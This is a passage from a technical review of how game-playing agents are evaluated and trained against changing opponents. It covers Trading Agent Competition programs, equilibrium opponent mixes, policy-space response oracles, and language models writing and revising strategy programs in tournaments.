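Because the programs remained available, Jordan and colleagues could also measure how much the agents had improved from 2005 to 2006. They used an equilibrium mix of four 2005 agents as the opponents and replaced one player with a 2006 agent. Under the 2005 rules, the new version of PhantAgent earned $5.33 million more than the old equilibrium payoff, the new TacTex $5.07 million more, and a version of Deep Maize $4.22 million more. The results were similar under the slightly different 2006 rules.

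The 2006 programs had a stable line-up, with two copies each of TacTex, PhantAgent and the semifinal version of Deep Maize. The same three programs made up a mixed equilibrium. Against opponents from this mix, all five 2005 programs did worse than these three. The 2005 Mertacor lost the least, $0.57 million, and would still have been a better choice than the version of Deep Maize that came third in the 2006 final. The 2005 TacTex, that year's champion, lost $5.96 million and ranked last of the eleven programs tested.

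So a champion's record could be a poor predictor of its results a year later, while a program that had finished third still did well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2005 programs because their designers had not written them for the 2006 rules.

Deep Maize's team revised the agent after the 2006 semifinals, mainly in how it bought components. The revised version did $0.95 million worse against the equilibrium mix than the version it replaced. An analysis with only the 2005 programs and the two versions of Deep Maize also favoured the older version. The team could in principle have run that analysis before the final, without knowing its rivals' 2006 programs.

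### An equilibrium mix as preparation for a final

Researchers testing a new agent must choose its opponents, and many use whatever programs are at hand. Jordan and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, line-ups close to equilibrium are more plausible. Teams have reasons to abandon a program they could profitably replace, and elimination removes programs that do badly. Records of early rounds still include both kinds of program. In the mixture formula, simulated games provide the outcomes under each profile, and the equilibrium provides a guess at how often each profile will occur.

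The argument also helps explain why Deep Maize's games against copies of itself predicted the 2005 final so poorly. Six copies of Deep Maize are far from an equilibrium in the choice of programs, because in the 2005 table a pair of them could gain at least $4.4 million by switching to Mertacor.

Stone and his co-authors considered an equilibrium strategy when they designed ATTac but rejected it, partly because they could not compute one for the travel game. An empirical game makes the computation easier by limiting the choice to a few programs. The designers also doubted that their opponents would play equilibrium strategies, and expected to gain more by adapting to how those opponents had behaved in earlier rounds. The 2005 final supports their doubt. A team preparing for the equilibrium mix would have spent 40 percent of its preparation on PhantAgent, which did not reach the final.

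An equilibrium strategy is not always the best one against the opponents an agent actually meets. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons, in *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition*, point out that it guarantees a minimum payoff in two-player zero-sum games. In games that have more players or aren't zero-sum, there may be several equilibria that give a player different payoffs, and the guarantee no longer holds. They propose judging equilibria by how many starting mixes of strategies lead to each under replicator dynamics. In a tournament, the current agent pool would be a natural starting mix.

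Jordan and colleagues raise a further objection to their own experiments. The released programs could adapt during a game but could not carry anything over to the next one, as several had done in the tournament. TacTex had learned between games in both 2005 and 2006, so its low ranking may partly reflect losing this ability. In Pardoe's later experiments with TacTex, learning from eight new games as well as old ones added only about $0.4 million, far less than the $5.96 million by which the 2005 version fell short. But that version may have learned other things between games, and its opponents in the table could not adapt to it from one game to the next either.

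Jordan and colleagues found that their ranking for 2006 broadly agreed with the tournament, with the top two finalists tied for first place in the ranking. This shows that an equilibrium mix can be a reasonable set of opponents for judging agents. It does not show whether a forecaster trained on games among that mix would predict a final better than one trained on the preceding rounds. To find out, a team would have to train the same forecaster on each set of games separately and compare the errors on the final.

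### Learning a reply and adding it to the table

An empirical game among existing programs can't show what a new one would do. For example, Tester, a new entry in Axelrod's second tournament, upset Tit for Two Tats. One remedy is to have a learning algorithm search for strategies that beat the current equilibrium, add any it finds to the payoff table, and recompute the equilibrium.

In *Learning Improved Entertainment Trading Strategies for the TAC Travel Game*, Schvartzman and Wellman replayed the game with chosen mixes of versions of the agent Walverine. By 2009 their group had run more than 200,000 games over almost five years. Even with the eight agents grouped into four pairs, each pair sharing a strategy, the 49 strategies in the final set allowed 270,725 line-ups, and the group had simulated 2.7 percent of them. They concentrated on mixes of two strategies, which can be analyzed with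 far fewer line-ups.

Before learning, the equilibrium was a mix of two strategies, both of which traded entertainment tickets by a simple hand-written rule taken from the rival agent whitebear. Three pairs played this mix while the fourth learned by trial and error how far above or below a ticket's estimated value to bid. After more than 900 games, the learner earned about 62 points more than the equilibrium payoff of 3,914. Once the learned strategy was added to the payoff table, the equilibrium was for everyone to use it.

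Schvartzman and Wellman then trained another learner against that equilibrium, and it gained only 20 points. The next equilibrium mixed the two learned strategies in proportions of about 30 to 70. Its average payoff was 3,964, compared with 3,975 when everyone used the first learned strategy. This small difference may be noise, but it would fit the pattern of the early bidder, in which a strategy that helps its first user makes everyone worse off as it spreads. Because the gain had shrunk from 62 points to 20, they expected little from a third round.

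### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind turned this cycle into a general procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to produce each new strategy:

1. Start with one or more strategies for each player and estimate their payoffs by simulation.
2. Compute a target mix of opponents from the table, such as an equilibrium.
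3. For each player, train a network against opponents drawn at random from that mix.
4. Add the new strategies to the table, simulate the missing games, and return to step 2.

When the target is an equilibrium and the replies are exact, this is the older double oracle method. In rock-paper-scissors, if the table contains only rock, the best reply is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is paper, and the best reply is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, no reply does better, and the process stops. A learner that trained only against the latest strategy would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever.

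Keeping the old strategies in the table therefore matters. Phelps and colleagues describe evolving populations that lose the ability to beat an extinct strategy, which can then return and succeed. PSRO keeps an old strategy in the table even when it has no share in the current mix, so if it becomes profitable again, the next equilibrium will include it.

Adding strategies does not always bring the players closer to equilibrium. In their survey, Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies. If players know only strategy 1, a player could gain 3 points by switching to the best strategy outside the known set. After they discover and adopt strategy 2, the possible gain rises to 4, and after strategy 3 it rises to 5. Only strategy 4 reduces it to zero. A competitor could improve against every known opponent and still become more vulnerable to an unknown one. The double oracle method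 does well in this example because strategy 4 is the best reply to strategy 1, so the method adds it to the table immediately.

In other games, the equilibrium can be a poor mix of opponents to train against. Lanctot and colleagues argued that a network trained this way overfits to the few strategies in the current mix and may do badly against others. One of their alternatives gives every strategy found so far at least a small probability and limits how much the mix changes from one round to the next. With an equal mix of all past strategies, PSRO is equivalent to fictitious play.

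The February 2025 version of Wellman and his co-authors' survey described PSRO as one of the most popular forms of empirical game-theoretic analysis. Research groups were speeding it up by training several replies in parallel and reusing what earlier networks had learned. Others combined training with a learned model of the game to get more out of each simulated game. But nobody had established which target mix was best for a given kind of game.

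For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, researchers had proposed as a target the mix of known strategies that leaves the least to gain from any strategy in the full game, including those not yet in the table. This target ensures steady progress, but it is difficult to find and did not always do as well as other targets in experiments. A compromise between this mix and the equilibrium of the known strategies seemed to perform reliably. Some earlier comparisons had been unfair because they judged each method's results by the rule that method used to choose training opponents, instead of judging all methods by one rule.

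Most of these studies measure how quickly the table comes to contain an approximate equilibrium of the full game, but a team preparing for a TAC final would want to know how a trained agent performs against the seven rivals it will face. The designers of those rivals may have found different replies or none at all. PSRO can supply opponents that no one has yet entered in a tournament, but it doesn't estimate how likely other teams are to enter them.

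## Experiments with populations of learning programs

In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each new network trains against opponents that stay fixed until its training ends. When several programs learn at once, an agent's data can go out of date within a single training run because the other programs have changed.

### Stored experience that goes out of date

Programs that learn by trial and error often keep a replay memory, a store of past situations, actions and rewards, and train on random samples from it. This gets more use out of each game and stops a neural network from fitting only the latest games. But when the other agents are learning too, much of the memory records how they used to behave.

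In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) studied the problem in small battles from the war game StarCraft. Three or five marines fought the same number of enemies controlled by the game's built-in program. Each marine had its own learner, which treated the other marines as part of its surroundings. The enemies' program never changed, so each marine's data went out of date only because its teammates were learning.

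Some earlier researchers had avoided stale data by switching the memory off or keeping it short. Foerster and colleagues found that even an uncorrected memory was better than none in every test. They then tried to correct it with importance weights. Each stored case's weight is the probability that the teammates would make the same moves now, divided by the probability when they made them. Suppose a single teammate has ten possible moves. Early in training it chose among them uniformly at random, but now it makes one move 98.2 percent of the time and each of the others 0.2 percent. An early case gets a weight of 9.8 if the teammate made the move it now prefers, and 0.02 otherwise.

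Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2, but as the marines' play became less random, most cases still counted for very little. Weighting helped only slightly, and only with feed-forward networks, which keep no memory of earlier moments.

Labelling each stored case with its stage of training worked much better. The label gave the number of training episodes so far and how often the marines chose actions at random. A network can then learn that the same position was worth less while its teammates were moving randomly, and the old cases keep their full weight. Feed-forward networks improved a lot. Recurrent networks, which remember earlier moments, gained less. In the three-marine battles they gained nothing, because the marines' movements already indicated roughly how far training had progressed.

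A forecaster in the travel game could similarly use the day of the seeding round as an input. But the marines' learners always had some stored cases from the current stage, while the seeding games include none from the final.

### Wrestlers that adapt between rounds

In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues combined individual learning with selection. Their agents were simulated multi-legged robots that wrestled in pairs. A robot won a bout by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. A match had many rounds of a few bouts each, and both wrestlers could change their strategies between rounds. The robots had three body types, and the researchers made the weaker types heavier until all three won about equally often.

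They compared four ways of dealing with a changing opponent. Some wrestlers did not adapt at all. Some used "tracking", which means continuing their ordinary training on the latest bouts. Others had a recurrent network that also received the results of earlier bouts and could adjust its play through its memory. The fourth method was meta-learning, in which a wrestler learns in advance how to adapt:

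1. It plays some bouts against one version of an opponent, using a starting strategy.
2. It makes three adjustments to the strategy on the basis of those bouts.
3. It tries the adjusted strategy against the opponent's next version.
4. It changes the starting strategy and the sizes of the adjustments so that step 3 would have gone better.

Step 3 rewards a wrestler for being ready for how its opponent will change, whereas an ordinary learner improves its play against the opponent it has just met.

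In a first test, the wrestlers met opponents that were not part of their training. These opponents were copies saved during earlier practice. Each round brought in the next copy, which had practiced for 90 more bouts, so the opponents improved on a fixed schedule whatever the wrestler did. The wrestler had only three bouts per round to adapt. In most cases, the meta-learners raised their win rates within about 100 bouts, while the others often got worse. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues allowed more than about 50 bouts per round, wrestlers that used tracking could also learn to compete. The meta-learners did about as well as before, because they always made just three adjustments from the same starting strategy.

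The population experiment began with 105 wrestlers, one for each combination of three bodies, seven pairings of network and adaptation method, and five stages of training. In each of 1,000 matches between random pairs, both wrestlers adapted over 100 rounds of three bouts. Recurrent networks did better than feed-forward ones. For each body and type of network, the meta-learners had the highest estimated skill.

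Al-Shedivat and colleagues then made ten copies of every wrestler, for a total of 1,050, and let them compete for ten generations. In each generation they matched 1,000 random pairs, removed the losers and duplicated the winners. Many kinds of wrestler soon disappeared, and the meta-learners came to dominate the population.

Selection can turn a modest advantage into a large majority. Suppose one kind of agent starts with 30 percent of the pool and wins 60 percent of its matches against the rest. If every agent plays once per generation and a copy of the winner replaces the loser, this kind's share reaches 76 percent after ten generations. The final population therefore shows which method was better but not the size of its advantage.

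The result also depends on the length of a round. Three bouts per round gave too little new data for tracking to work, but tracking might have had the advantage in a population with 90 bouts per round. Similarly, in the supply chain game, Pardoe's models that were trained only on new games needed about eight of them to catch up.

Every wrestler returned to its original trained state before each ranking match. If the wrestlers were also reset this way during the ten generations, the survivors passed on their way of adapting but nothing they had learned about particular opponents. In terms of Price's equation, all the change between generations would then have come from selection.

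### Selection among language models

Language models, which are neural networks trained on text, can also adapt during a match without remembering it afterwards. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered some in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with selection, much like Axelrod's simulated generations. The usual pool of 24 held two copies each of ten hand-written programs, a model from OpenAI and a Gemini model from Google. Before each move, a model saw the rules, the probability that the match would end after each move, and up to 20 earlier moves of the match, but it kept no record of other matches.

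After each of the five phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to whole numbers. The table shows the final counts in the three main tournaments with the newer models.

| Chance that the match ends after each move | OpenAI model | Gemini model | Most numerous strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | a program that estimates the opponent's type (7) |
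| 25% | 2 | 2 | all twelve equal |
| 75% | 0 | 16 | Gemini model |

The OpenAI model's success in long matches would have been a poor guide to its results in short ones. When matches were likely to end at once, Gemini cooperated on 2 percent of its moves, while the OpenAI model cooperated on 96 percent and was extinct by the third phase. In this case, the main cause of the different result was a change in the rules, which a forecaster would have known about in advance.

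Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the unchanged pool in the 25 percent tournament as a stable equilibrium, but rounding may account for some of the stability. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12 percent above the average to gain a third copy, or about 13 percent below it to lose one, so smaller differences in success did not change the counts.

The researchers also compared older and newer models, but they replaced both companies' models at the same time, so a change in Gemini's overall results could come from Gemini or from its new rival. Gemini's matches against a fixed program are easier to interpret. Its average rose from 29 points a match to 38 against a program that repeats its move after a good result and switches after a bad one. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, and match lengths were random.

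### What models do with the record of past rounds

In newer tournaments, language models write the competing programs and revise them between rounds, much as TAC's designers did. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight models of that year compete in pairs in six programming games, including poker and simulated tank combat. Each tournament lasted 15 rounds. Before each round, a model had up to 30 steps to study detailed logs of every earlier round and edit its code, and then the two programs played each other. Apart from the logs, the only information a model kept between rounds was what it had written in its files.

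All the models had the same tools and instructions, so differences between their results come mainly from the models. When Yang and colleagues later tested three of the models with a richer set of tools, the results barely changed.

Most of the models made poor use of the record. Yang and colleagues had another model judge whether each round's edits were based on anything the competing model had read or tested, and checked a sample of these judgments by hand. Every model except two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet made edits without such a basis in more than 65 percent of rounds. Models often read only the first lines of a log, or just calculated their latest win rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall winner, gave unsupported explanations of its losses in 17 percent of rounds overall and 46 percent of rounds in one game. It tested its changes in 56 percent of rounds, while two other models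 did so in only about a fifth.

Yang and colleagues also take the models' low rate of recovery after a loss as evidence that they adapt badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model won 97 percent of rounds against two thirds of its opponents and 20 percent against the rest, and nobody changed a program, it would win 71 percent of rounds overall but only 25 percent of those after a loss, because most of its losses would be to the stronger opponents.

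A test with fixed opponents gives better evidence that changing opponents were not the whole problem. Each model worked its way up a ranked list of programs written by people, revising its code between rounds. None of the 2025 models reached the top of either of the two lists. They again got stuck mainly because they drew unsupported conclusions and made changes without testing them.

Showing models their opponents' code did not reliably help. In one game, Yang and colleagues gave three of the models the code their opponent had used in the previous round, which the opponent revised before the next one. GPT-5's win rate rose by 8 percentage points, though it opened the code in only 13 percent of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in almost every round, and its win rate fell slightly.

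The result of one round still helped predict the next. In two-player matches of the same game, the winner of one round also won the next 82 percent of the time. With six players the figure was 52 percent, well above the 17 percent expected if all six were equally good.

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gave the models even more information by letting each one read all the logs and all its rivals' code after every round. To measure improvement, it scored each version of a program against every version from every round. Using the same opponents for every version prevents a model's score from rising just because its rivals got worse in the latest round.

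A good start did not guarantee improvement. In chess, the Claude model wrote one of the best first programs, but its later versions tended to be weaker. In the board game Gomoku, a Gemini model started badly and then improved more than any other in its group. In another test, Fu and colleagues compared what the models did in the second round when they had different records. The table gives their Gomoku scores (higher is better).

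| Model | Round 1 | Round 2, own results only | Round 2, all results and rivals' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Doubao | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| GPT | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Qwen | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

With each kind of record, one model improved and the other five got worse. The scores vary so widely that single entries may be partly luck. Repeated runs of the first two rounds gave similar rankings, but Fu and colleagues ran each longer sequence only once.

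Sharing code also changed the pool. In Texas Hold'em, two models largely abandoned their own programs and copied a rival's. Over the four rounds, the gap between the best and worst scores in that game tended to narrow. When losing competitors copy a strategy, it spreads much as it would through selection, but the competitors' names stay the same.

The same study included commercial coding agents, each with its own model and tools, so their results cannot show whether the model or the tools caused differences in performance.

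### Learning from games without changing the model

The effect of a record is easier to isolate when the model stays the same. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had language models play a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and attacks. After every four games, a stronger "teacher" model read the games a weaker "student" had played and wrote a handbook of at most eight pieces of advice. The student received the handbook in its later games, and only the handbook changed.

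As a comparison, the teacher wrote a handbook from the rules alone. Using it, the student, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost all ten games to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. With seven handbooks based on past games, the student won 35 of 70. The rules-only handbook covered every part of the game but left the choices to the student, while the others all prescribed one particular opening and army. The result favours using data, but it is a weak test of forecasts from a model, because the teacher wrote general advice rather than computing how an opponent would play, which Walverine did.

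Artiles and colleagues also compared two teachers that read the record of games differently. One saw the games in order and revised its previous handbook, while the other saw them unlabelled and in no particular order, and wrote each handbook from scratch. The table shows how many of 20 games the student won against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with each handbook. Without a handbook, the student had won two.

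| Sets of four training games | Revised handbook | Handbook written from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 11 | 17 |
| 9 | 10 | 17 |
| 12 | 14 | 18 |

The teacher that revised its work did 89 percent of its reading in the latest four games. Since the training opponents never changed, old games were as relevant as new ones, and favouring the new ones wasted data. Favouring them might have helped against changing opponents. The comparison is also confounded because the teacher that started from scratch could take more steps to examine the games. Artiles and colleagues tried each teacher only once.

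### Does beating old opponents predict beating new ones?

Success against a single opponent predicts little about success against others. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They developed a specialist to beat each of 294 programs written by people. Between them, the specialists beat or tied 96 percent of the human programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 28 percent.

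They then developed a sequence of programs, each against the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 separate runs, later champions on average beat or tied more programs from a large set of human-written programs that they had not been developed against. The same fixed model made all the revisions with the same instructions, so the improvement came from the growing series of opponents and the search through possible programs. Unlike live competitors, however, the earlier champions never changed in response.

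Kumar and colleagues also built a simple statistical model to predict a program's success from the text of its code alone. It explained 46 percent of the variation in how many human-written programs a new program could beat or tie. A forecaster could use a similar model for an opponent with no record, if its code is available. But all the programs in this test came from the same procedure, so the model might be less accurate for a program by a different author.

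In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared their system, FAMOU, which adds new opponents as it runs, with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept a fixed set. The game was capture the flag between two teams of three simulated boats. In FAMOU, a language model rewrites whole strategy programs, and each new champion joins the opponents that later programs must beat. FAMOU also gives more weight to the opponent that is hardest for the champion. After 400 revisions, Li and colleagues tested the programs against five opponents from the development phase and five new ones.

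| System | Model that wrote the code | Win rate, familiar opponents | Win rate, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69% | 31% |
| FAMOU | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 53% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 26% |

When DeepSeek wrote the code, a team that looked only at results against familiar opponents would have chosen ShinkaEvolve, which won about half as often as FAMOU against new ones. Changing the model that wrote the code also made a large difference to the same system's results, so a comparison between two teams that used different systems and different models could not separate the effect of the system from that of the model.

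Adding champions explains only part of FAMOU's advantage. FAMOU also retested promising programs in 20 games per opponent, because scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests, and picking programs on three games would mostly have selected lucky ones. All the systems made the same number of revisions, but FAMOU used more computing. Li and colleagues removed each of its features, with one run per version, and found that each contributed.

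A FAMOU program also entered a real competition in 2026, where it came first on physical hardware and third in simulation. It could therefore beat other teams' programs as well as those its developers had held out.

Which opponents an agent trains against can matter more than how well it does against them. In *TextCraft*, Artiles and colleagues trained the student GPT-5.6 Luna against different simple programs, then tested its handbooks in 80 games against eight language models.

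| Training opponent | Wins after three sets of games | Wins after six sets of games |
|---|---|---|
| Builds only soldiers | 58 | 63 |
| Attacks early | 63 | 44 |
| Builds only marauders | 32 | 23 |
| Plays at random | 34 | 19 |
| All four in turn | 50 | 50 |

Luna lost its first four training games against the program that built only marauders, then won the next twenty. It had learned to build only strikers, which are good against marauders but bad against the armies that the language models built. Training against soldiers taught it to build marauders, and many of the language models relied on soldiers. Winning consistently in training was therefore no sign that Luna would succeed against other opponents. Mixed training produced a result between the best and the worst, and it may be the safest choice for a team that doesn't know its future opponents. Each case had only one training run.

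Opponents that adapted during a game were much harder to beat. In the main experiment, Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 together won two of 160 games against Claude Opus 5. The students often began with the opening their handbook recommended, but Haiku had no effective response once Opus countered it.

Agents that do well in one pool can even do badly in another. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes a card game in which agents learned partly by playing saved copies of themselves and partly by playing fixed opponents. One training recipe used the fixed opponents much more often. Its agents ranked first against all four outside opponents, which were a random player, a hand-written program and two language models, but came near the bottom in a playoff among the 20 trained agents. The same recipe without the extra practice against fixed opponents did worse against every outside opponent, which supports the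 explanation that varied practice made the difference. A forecaster with only the playoff results would have ranked the recipes badly for a tournament open to outsiders.

### Cycles and lost improvements

A new champion may beat the previous one and still lose to an older one. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found 77 percent fewer of these cycles when each new program trained against the last ten champions instead of only the latest.

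With either length of history, champions became better on average against unfamiliar human-written programs. Champions can therefore improve against outsiders while still beating one another in cycles, so a rising average does not guarantee that the latest champion would beat every earlier one.

Keeping a long history is awkward when the strategies are long texts. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) uses a language model to condense all of an opponent's past strategies into one description, then looks for the best reply to that description. This saves space but can lose information. If an opponent has sometimes attacked early and sometimes late, the best reply to a blend of the two strategies may work poorly against both.

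Improvements can also disappear without any change in the opponents. Luna's results after training against the early attacker fell from 63 wins to 44, even though it had won every training game since the second set. With only victories to study, the teacher raised its recommended limit on workers from 8 or 9 to between 20 and 24. This left less for the army, but the training opponent was too weak to expose the mistake. Fu and colleagues saw similar reversals in *CATArena*, where models often replaced a good program with a worse one.

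One remedy is to test each revision before adopting it. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to auctions where four language models revise their written bidding advice at the same time. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In equilibrium, each agent bids 75 percent of what the item is worth to it, but the agents started with advice to bid 90 percent.

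One method saves a copy of every agent's advice after each generation. To judge a proposed revision, it tests the old and new advice against the same saved opponents, with the same item values, and adopts the new advice only if the average gain is large enough. Suppose an item is worth 80 to an agent, and the old advice is to bid 72 while the new advice is to bid 64. If the highest rival bid is 60, an agent following the new advice earns 16 instead of 8. If the highest rival bid is 70, the agent loses the auction and earns nothing instead of 8. Whether the revision raises the average profit depends on how often each case occurs among the saved opponents.

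Over 15 generations, agents that used this test stayed close to equilibrium, while agents that only reviewed their own results and revised their advice drifted away. By one estimate, the agents without the test could still gain almost five times as much as those with it by switching to a better strategy. In a second game, where firms choose how much to produce, the test also left agents closer to equilibrium, but by a smaller margin.

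Agents that used the test also made far fewer revisions, and some of the benefit may have come from changing less. Another limitation is that the test rejects a revision that would help only against the opponents' next versions. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained their wrestlers to face those versions by using saved opponents in the order in which they had developed. A team with dated copies of its rivals' programs could do the same, as long as the rivals continued to change in a similar way.
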